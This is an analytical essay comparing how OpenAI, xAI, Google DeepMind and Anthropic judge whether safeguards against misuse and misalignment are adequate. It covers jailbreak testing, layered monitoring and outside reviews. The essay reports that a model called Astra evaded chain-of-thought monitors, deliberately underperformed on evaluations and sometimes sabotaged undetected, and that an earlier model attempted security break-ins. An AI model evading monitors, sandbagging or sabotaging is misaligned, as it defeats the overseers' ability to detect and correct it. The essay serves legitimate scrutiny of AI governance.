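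The seventh step gives the leadership considerable freedom. The leadership's responsibilities include "accepting any residual risks", and it can make decisions without the SAG's participation. It also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Most of this was already true in 2023, but the leadership now has to decide whether a risk is small enough, rather than whether a model is above or below a grade with a published definition.

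### One claim in place of another

Readers of version 2 will find a long appendix of safeguards, from refusal training to identity checks, but OpenAI calls them "illustrative". It warns against reading the appendix as a definitive or comprehensive list of what it will apply to a given launch, and notes that many of the techniques need further research. No deployment safeguard in the appendix is compulsory. (OpenAI treats the security controls for High models differently and requires a list of practices.)

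The requirement against misuse is that every plausible known way of enabling severe harm is sufficiently addressed by "one or more" of three claims:

| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Evidence it might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Attackers cannot get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks | Red-team success for given resources; results of jailbreak benchmarks and of bounties for finding jailbreaks; how common jailbreaks were in earlier deployments |
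| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch attackers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | How much misuse the monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms; response times of human reviewers; time taken to patch a new jailbreak; how easily red-teamers create accounts without detection |
| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it in a way that poses the risk | Gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |

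The requirement is strict in that it covers every known path. OpenAI cannot leave one open because the others are closed, but it can choose which claims to rely on within each path. If one claim is enough, a strong claim can make up for one that fails. For example, OpenAI could release a model whose refusals skilled jailbreakers quickly defeat, provided it could show that monitoring catches the jailbreakers in time.

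There are good reasons to let one safeguard make up for weaknesses in another. Fast detection can make up for some successful jailbreaks, as Anthropic argued in 2024. A vaccine laboratory may also need answers that a classifier would block, and if OpenAI has vetted the laboratory properly, robustness against its staff adds little. The drawback is that no single safeguard has to achieve a particular result. The framework lets the company rely on monitoring if red-teamers break the refusals before release, and restrict access if monitoring is too slow, though each of these decisions may be sensible.

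Whether one layer can safely make up for another depends on how far their failures overlap. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help. Testing each layer separately, OpenAI has found that 5% of attempts get past the model's refusals, and that monitoring stops 90% of attempts and misses 10%. These figures do not settle how many attempts get past both:

| Scenario | Attempts past refusals | Attempts past both layers | Overall rate |
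|---|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently, so monitoring misses 10% of the attempts that get past refusals | 500 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Monitoring misses half of the attempts that get past refusals | 500 | 250 | 2.5% |
| Monitoring misses all of the attempts that get past refusals | 500 | 500 | 5% |
| A universal jailbreak defeats the refusals, and monitoring still misses 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
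| The universal jailbreak defeats monitoring as well | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

If the failures are independent, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. More generally, it is 5% multiplied by the share of those successful attempts that monitoring also misses, which can be anything from zero to one. There is reason to expect that share to be well above 10%, because an attacker who writes a request in code, or breaks it into harmless-looking pieces, hides its purpose from both the model and the monitor.

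In the first three scenarios, refusals meet a 95% threshold and monitoring meets a 90% threshold, yet ten times as many attempts succeed in the third as in the first. Strict thresholds for each safeguard would therefore not be enough to determine the level of risk, even if OpenAI published them. OpenAI would have to test both layers together. At these rates, the test need not take many attempts, since 1,000 would produce about five successes in the first scenario and about 50 in the third.

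The old approach had the advantage of calling for tests of the model with its safeguards in place, which could have revealed layers that fail together. Version 2 requires an overall assessment of residual risk in the Safeguards Report, and a careful team would use it to look for overlapping failures. But the framework doesn't require anyone to attack all the layers at once.

In the fourth scenario, monitoring is the only safeguard left, and the rate rises to 10%, 20 times the figure for independent failures. Monitoring may work better than this suggests against an attacker who needs several answers. If each attempt has a separate 90% chance of detection, and OpenAI closes an account at the first detection, only one account in 1,000 will yield three answers before it is closed. A jailbreak that also evades the monitor would remove that protection.

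### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the opposite approach and published numbers. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), issued in August of that year, its condition for deploying a system is "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries come from an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A second limit concerns the risk of losing control of a model. It requires a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

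xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier document in December, repeats both limits word for word. The company issued another version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), at the end of June 2026, so the December limits may no longer be current.

A limit of one in 20 leaves little to judgment, but a model can meet it and still give attackers the answers they need. The answer rate is an average over questions, so it doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few of them. If the benchmark had 200 restricted queries and a model always answered the same nine, its rate would be 4.5% and it would pass. An attacker who needed those nine answers would get them on the first attempt. If the failures were instead random, at a rate just under 5%, an attacker who asked one question 14 times would have about an even chance of getting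 an answer, and asking 60 times would raise the chance to about 95%.

The limit also omits most of the other elements of an adequacy test. xAI did not specify whether the restricted queries include jailbreaks, or how hard the testers must try. In practice, it does some jailbreak testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes an internal set of jailbreak templates, which staff use to check whether the model will answer requests it previously refused. xAI reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. However, each template is a single message, so the tests do not imitate an attacker who adapts during a conversation. The limit on dishonesty is even weaker, because a model that lies in 49% of the test cases would pass.

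*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that complying with them is little evidence of safety. It also complains that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the one-in-20 limit. xAI wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, did not currently pose serious concerns, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post objects that the limit contains no exception based on how people will use a model.

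Critics can make that objection only because xAI had committed to a specific number. Under a standard like OpenAI's, the argument about programming use would be one consideration in the judgment, and critics could only reply that the argument was poor. A lax limit does little to make a model safe, but it can make it easier to see when a company is finding reasons not to follow its own policy.

### The missing level of assurance

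Critics of OpenAI's version 2 have the opposite complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. The post considers the new framework clearly better than the old one, with a more careful account of how evaluations and mitigations fit together and more attention to risks from misaligned models inside the company. But it still calls the framework underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment risks.

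A level of assurance would specify how sure the SAG must be, and of what. A hypothetical example is at least 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 determined beginners could get the help they need. The closest requirement in version 2 is that the SAG be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two members could honestly sign that finding even if one put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100 and the other at one in 100,000.

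The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that developers retain discretion at key decision points, which limits outside scrutiny. It argues that without more specific and binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for assessing whether current practices are adequate.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the objection directly. It came closest before the criticism, when it announced the new version in April 2025 and said the update introduced "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize' those risks in practice". This is a fair description of the procedure. The beta did not require OpenAI to match safeguards to threat paths, choose a measure for each safeguard or write a Safeguards Report. These steps make gaps harder to overlook. But the requirements only set out what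 the SAG must examine, and they don't specify how low the risk must be when it has finished.

The company could also argue that a numerical level would be falsely precise. Nobody can measure the probability of a rare catastrophe to within a factor of ten, and a committee that had to state one might choose a figure to fit the decision it preferred. This is a serious argument against requiring a probability of catastrophe, but a much weaker one against publishing the efficacy thresholds, because those concern things that testers can count and OpenAI's staff already have to choose them. Publishing the thresholds would not solve the problem of overlapping failures, but it would at least let outsiders see whether each safeguard had done what the company expected.

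### The standard after April 2025

In May 2026 OpenAI restated its test for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". The document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers but gives no figure for the residual risk OpenAI would accept at any of them, referring only to "appropriate safety margins".

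A useful addition requires OpenAI to document why it considers the risk acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If OpenAI wrote, for example, that its justification depended on patching every universal jailbreak within two days, it would have a definite point at which to reconsider, but the clause does not require conditions that precise.

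When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it had not worked out what safeguards a model with Critical capabilities would need. It said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyberattack capability in Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios, OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework on 18 August because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra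 as Critical and said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later, still under the April 2025 version of the framework, which appears to be the latest it has published.

The update that OpenAI had expected to make therefore did not come first. OpenAI had not promised to make it first, however, and can argue that its August and September posts specified the Critical safeguards that the framework called for. Parts of those posts are definite. The 18 August post describes a monitoring system for training and testing that urgently alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams if a model probably violates a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

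The conditions for the release were less exact. The safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, a large improvement on the 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not state what rate Astra had to reach. For the remaining 8.5%, OpenAI relied on classifiers, later detection of misuse, and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities, so its case drew on all three claims. The remaining risk depends on how many of those successful jailbreaks also got past the classifiers, which the announcement did not report.

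A rate of 8.5% would exceed xAI's limit of one in 20, but this does not show that Astra refuses less reliably than xAI's models, because the tests differ. xAI's limit applies to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, while OpenAI's tests consisted of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which are probably harder to refuse.

OpenAI also had to consider harm from the model acting on its own. For this threat, version 2 again allows "one or more" claims, from a list of five that includes the claims that the model has good values and that human or AI overseers would detect and prevent harmful actions. The evidence for good values became stronger, but the evidence for effective oversight became weaker. In tests with planted targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety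 overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra had become harder to monitor. It was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

OpenAI treats good alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and under version 2 it may let stronger evidence for alignment make up for weaker evidence for monitoring. This is difficult because monitoring matters most when alignment has failed, and a misaligned model may try to evade its monitors. The detection rate on ordinary misbehaviour would then be a poor guide to how well monitoring works when the company needs it. OpenAI says that the evasion occurred largely in tests where it had instructed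 the model to evade, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall, but it is continuing to investigate. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce were beginning independent evaluations of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

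## Adequacy decided in the developer's own reports

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a Safeguards Report by the company's own staff before deciding whether a risk is sufficiently minimized. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar processes. At all three companies, staff write an argument that the model is safe enough, and more senior people at the same company decide whether to accept it. Operators of oil platforms, military aircraft and nuclear plants have written such arguments, called safety cases, for decades, with mixed results.

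### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim about a system in a particular use, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. The better ones also record the ways the argument could be wrong and what the authors did about each.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a short one for AI in 2025, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the risk from people misusing its assistant low. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

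- Claim: with the safeguards in place, the assistant adds little to the risk of a catastrophe.
- Argument: getting past the safeguards takes so much effort that most people who might misuse the assistant give up.
- Evidence: red-teamers attack the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort they need. It puts that figure into a model that estimates how much harm to expect.
- Doubts: real attackers may be better than the red-teamers, or more patient than the developer assumes, and somebody may post a working jailbreak online.

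In an example calculation with invented numbers, 1,000 people a year seriously consider using the assistant to make a weapon. One in 10,000 would succeed without it, and one in 1,000 with its full help. An unprotected assistant therefore adds 1,000 × 0.0009 = 0.9 expected successes a year. Red-teamers need 100 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that 95% of the people considering an attack would give up before then. That leaves 50 people who get the help, which reduces the figure to 0.045 a year, or one extra catastrophe about every 22 years.

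The estimated risk depends mostly on the assumption that 95% of attackers give up, which red-teaming cannot test. If only half gave up, the estimate would be ten times higher. If a public jailbreak cut the effort to an hour and only 10% gave up, it would be 0.81, almost as high as with no safeguards. To account for new jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep updating the estimate after release, so that it rises when one appears.

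A safety case has an advantage over a red-teaming result alone because it shows which assumptions connect a finding such as "the testers needed 100 hours" to harm. But even if the calculation were perfect, someone would still have to decide whether one extra catastrophe every 22 years is acceptable. It presumably is not, but a safety case does not settle who should make that decision.

### What other industries learned

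In Britain's offshore oil industry, the operator writes a safety case for each installation and may not run the installation until the regulator has accepted the case. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and regulations followed in 1992.

In the best-known failure of a safety case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review of the accident, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent it. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems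 had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signed off on the work without checking it properly.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches.

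Defenders of safety cases have several replies. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but rename them "risk cases" and make them much shorter, so that the people writing them would start from what could go wrong. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has pointed out that certifying a system against a list of standards also relies on an argument that following the list makes it safe, but nobody writes that argument down. He and Robin Bloomfield have proposed that writers and reviewers search for "defeaters", or doubts that would undermine the case, and record how they resolved each one.

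I find no reason in any of this to prefer an unwritten judgment to a written one.

But the replies depend on somebody having the time and motive to attack the case, and the Nimrod review shows that appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee this. For AI developers, the main things to check are therefore who looks for reasons to doubt the case and what happens when they find one.

### Google DeepMind: from graded levels to safety cases

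Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, gave safety cases a smaller role. It listed four levels of deployment safeguards, from 0 to 3. Level 0 was ordinary safety training and filtering, and level 1 added safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability, with periodic red-teaming. At level 2, the company would use a safety case to set a robustness target and deploy the model "only after the robustness of safeguards has been demonstrated to meet the target". Level 3 meant preventing any access to the capability, which the company called an open research problem.

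Level 2 came close to an outcome test, since Google DeepMind would set a target and then check whether the safeguards met it. But the company had not yet decided which capabilities required which level, so the framework did not commit it to level 2 for any particular model.

The second version, from February 2025, dropped the deployment levels. Under it, staff develop, test and improve the safeguards and a safety case together. General release happens "only after the appropriate corporate governance body determines the safety case" for each capability threshold to be adequate. The framework names three councils within Google and Google DeepMind as examples of such bodies.

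This broadened the commitment to every misuse threshold that a model reached. The framework also no longer requires a separate target, though a council can still ask its staff to set one. The council judges the argument as a whole.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company described these reviews as detailed analyses showing how risks had been reduced to "manageable levels". Under version 3.1, of April 2026, the company still judged for itself whether risks had reached that level.

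### Anthropic's Safeguards Reports

Anthropic adopted a similar process in October 2024, which it said was inspired by safety case methods. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, staff compile a Safeguards Report once a model needs ASL-3 protection. The report makes an "affirmative case" that the company has met the listed criteria, documents how it met them, and recommends whether to deploy the model.

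The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination". If they decide to go ahead, they first share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The two executives must also reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

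If Anthropic could not show that it met the criteria, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. It could use interim measures to fill the gap, but if those were also inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the shortfall was in security, delete the weights. The executives had much more freedom in judging whether the argument was good enough than in deciding what to do if it was not.

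### From safeguards to overall risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced Safeguards Reports with Risk Reports. These cover the company's capability evaluations, its safeguards, the risk that remains from each threat, and whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. Under *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the same two executives approve the reports.

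| | Safeguards Report (version 2.2) | Risk Report (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the safeguards meet the criteria for this capability threshold? | How much catastrophic risk remains, and do the benefits justify it? |
| Timing | Before deployment above the threshold | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some more capable models |
| What the CEO and RSO determine | Whether the company has satisfied the required safeguards | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what to do about deployment and development |
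| If the case fails | Restrict deployment and scaling | No fixed consequence, apart from delays in some situations that depend on competitors |
| Board and trust | Informed before the company proceeds | Informed promptly after approval |
| Public version | Summary | Full report with redactions |

In 2025, Anthropic's executives had to find the safeguards adequate, but in 2026 they have to find the risk assessment adequate. A frank and well-argued report could meet the 2026 requirement even if it concluded that a model poses a serious risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It must then explain why it considers the risk justified, but the policy sets no level above which a risk cannot be justified.

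Anthropic had to complete a Safeguards Report before releasing a model. A Risk Report describes the models in use on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so most of what it assesses has already been released. The RSO still has to approve deployment decisions between reports, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But the policy does not make release depend on a completed Risk Report, whereas Google DeepMind's wording makes general release depend on an approved safety case.

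In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They welcome the new policy's coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the explanation of why Anthropic decided to proceed. They wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier developer published its reasoning in such a structured way. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, largely because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied it.

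They still concluded that, without broader outside review, Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". They suggested requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level. Anthropic requires approval by the board and the trust only when a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in its decision to proceed.

### A Risk Report as a safety case

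The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, closely follows the pattern of a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that known misalignment would probably run into other protections before causing catastrophic harm. A separate section lists four doubts, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

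The third claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning unnoticed dangerous goals that affect a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, its review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. In each, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

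Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are largely independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start out even, and each piece of evidence on its own would divide them by four. If the pieces are independent, the odds fall to 256 to 1 against, a probability of about 0.4%. If all four reflect the same underlying fact, such as that the model behaves well whenever someone is watching, the odds fall only to 4 to 1 against, a probability of 20%.

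The sub-claim about earlier models also somewhat resembles the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Past experience is evidence, and Anthropic does not rely on it alone, but that experience becomes weaker evidence as the models become more capable and do more of the company's work.

In the report, Claude, Anthropic's own family of models, reviews the misalignment argument. A model may well spot errors that people miss, but Claude's opinion is a weak check on whether Claude itself is trustworthy. Anthropic's recommendations for more advanced AI warn that models might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment.

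### The checks on the reports

Internal critics have a stronger position than they did in 2025. Under version 2.2, staff feedback on a Safeguards Report served mainly to improve later reports, although the executives would probably ask for it before high-stakes decisions. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must seek comprehensive feedback on every Risk Report, focusing on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the RSO with the report before they decide, and then to the board and the trust. This partly answers Leveson's criticism, though the executives can overrule the critics.

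Anthropic must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to share that report with all staff who had regular clearance, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. The company gave its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information as reasons for the change. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose at least one recipient who does not answer to the RSO.

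Anthropic may remove material from the public version for legal, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or other reasons. It aims to explain each redaction briefly.

Outside review is compulsory only if two conditions hold together:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.
2. The report is "significantly redacted", so that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can make this finding.

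Reaching the biological weapons threshold does not count towards the first condition. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted account of its safeguards against biological misuse, perhaps for good reasons, and the policy would not by itself require anyone outside the company to review the full version. The trust can request such a review, but it has had this power only since April 2026. It must also approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it.

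A compulsory review would be fairly thorough. The reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic had to withhold for legal reasons, and could publish whatever they liked except confidential information. They would publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, but would not approve anything. Anthropic's executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week of those two bodies. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days and says it will try to move the review earlier.

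A third party also audits Anthropic's compliance with the policy about once a year. The audit covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as it did under version 2.2. An auditor could find that Anthropic had failed to collect internal feedback, but would have no mandate to find that executives were wrong to disagree with the feedback they received.

### What outside reviewers found

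Anthropic has sought more outside review than its policy requires, starting before Risk Reports existed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and a critique by two named employees. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis.

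METR was much more critical of the first full Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Some of that evidence came from a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the results showed little because of the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

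The chief executive and the RSO have to determine whether the assessment is adequate. They had approved this one, but an expert reader found that it did not support its conclusion. The policy does not require them to reconsider in that situation, but the criticism did have some effect. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic used the August report to retroactively worsen its earlier rating for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The executives had evidently approved an assessment that rested on a mistaken belief about the safeguards. But the public learned of the gap from a Risk Report, which counts in favour of such reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*,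 writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of them at first, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, provided it is not silently leaving out the worst.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, which a compulsory review under the policy would not have allowed. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the process.

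METR had far more access for the section on automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers between August and October.

The dispute was over a numerical threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies a measure of effective computing power by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 9², or 81.

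In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean multiplying by about 76 instead of 81. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

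METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July, the coverage date. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate as a statement of its best estimate, but it left out an uncertainty that mattered, because crossing the threshold is also the first condition for compulsory outside review. Anthropic's finding that it was just below the threshold meant that it did not have to submit the report to anyone. METR's access shows that Anthropic was not using the finding to avoid scrutiny. But the company still decides when it has crossed a threshold that brings extra obligations, so the perverse incentive it had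 criticised in its old policy remains in a milder form.

Outsiders cannot easily resolve the disagreement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's RSO, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

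Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had just told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

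In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the criterion, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The next significantly redacted Risk Report will therefore probably require outside review. This is uncertain because the review rule applies to reports that cover a "highly capable" model, while Anthropic's finding was about the pace of progress and future models. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret it.

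## Standards set by earlier safeguards and by competitors

A table in Anthropic's 2026 policy lists the company's safeguards beside a stricter standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic measures its own safeguards partly against classifiers it built in early 2025, and promises to meet the stricter standard only when its competitors are in certain positions.

### A plan and a recommendation

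Each row of the table in Anthropic's policy begins with a capability threshold. The middle column summarises what the company plans to do at that threshold whatever its competitors do, and the right-hand column gives what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
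|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | A similar argument that holds even for well-resourced attackers | No statement |
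| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automated AI research | Security research, logging, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, Risk Reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering users, insiders and the models themselves | Expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, without a guarantee |

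In the first row, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with vetting of exempted users, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. The recommendation beside it is closer to the old red-teaming test. A developer would probably need to make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, but says it can't guarantee it will do so against attackers who keep adapting.

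If attackers found a way around the classifiers and it kept working for months, Anthropic would fall short of its recommendation but could still be keeping its promise, provided the 2025 classifiers would have done no better.

A footnote makes it less clear what the promise commits Anthropic to. It describes the middle column as an overview of commitments from the rest of the policy and associated documents, not a set of separate plans, but no other section of the policy mentions classifiers. The closest provision is a rule that once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report.

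Suppose Anthropic's Risk Report in August describes a classifier that checks every answer about pathogens, and in September Anthropic switches it off for one product. Under the reporting rule alone, Anthropic could comply by disclosing the change in its next report, up to six months after the last. Anthropic also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not cover temporary changes. If the promise in the table applies independently of the reporting rule, disclosing the change would not be enough. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides which interpretation is correct.

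A duty to report changes can still influence what a company does. Holden Karnofsky, who according to Williams and Freund led the development of version 3, worked on Anthropic's 2025 Safeguards Report. He says that when colleagues proposed changing the classifiers or exempting a customer, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

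Sharma, Tong and colleagues described Anthropic's original system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers, some harmful and some harmless. The researchers translated the examples into other languages and reworded them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained two classifiers on the examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

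Anthropic tested the system in three ways:

- **Bug bounty.** In a two-month trial of a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The reward was up to $15,000, and nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.
- **Automated attacks.** The researchers tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on a revised version. Without the classifiers, 86% succeeded. With them, 4.4% did. The revised version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests than the unprotected model, and needed about 24% more computing power.
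- **Public demonstration.** In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version that guarded eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

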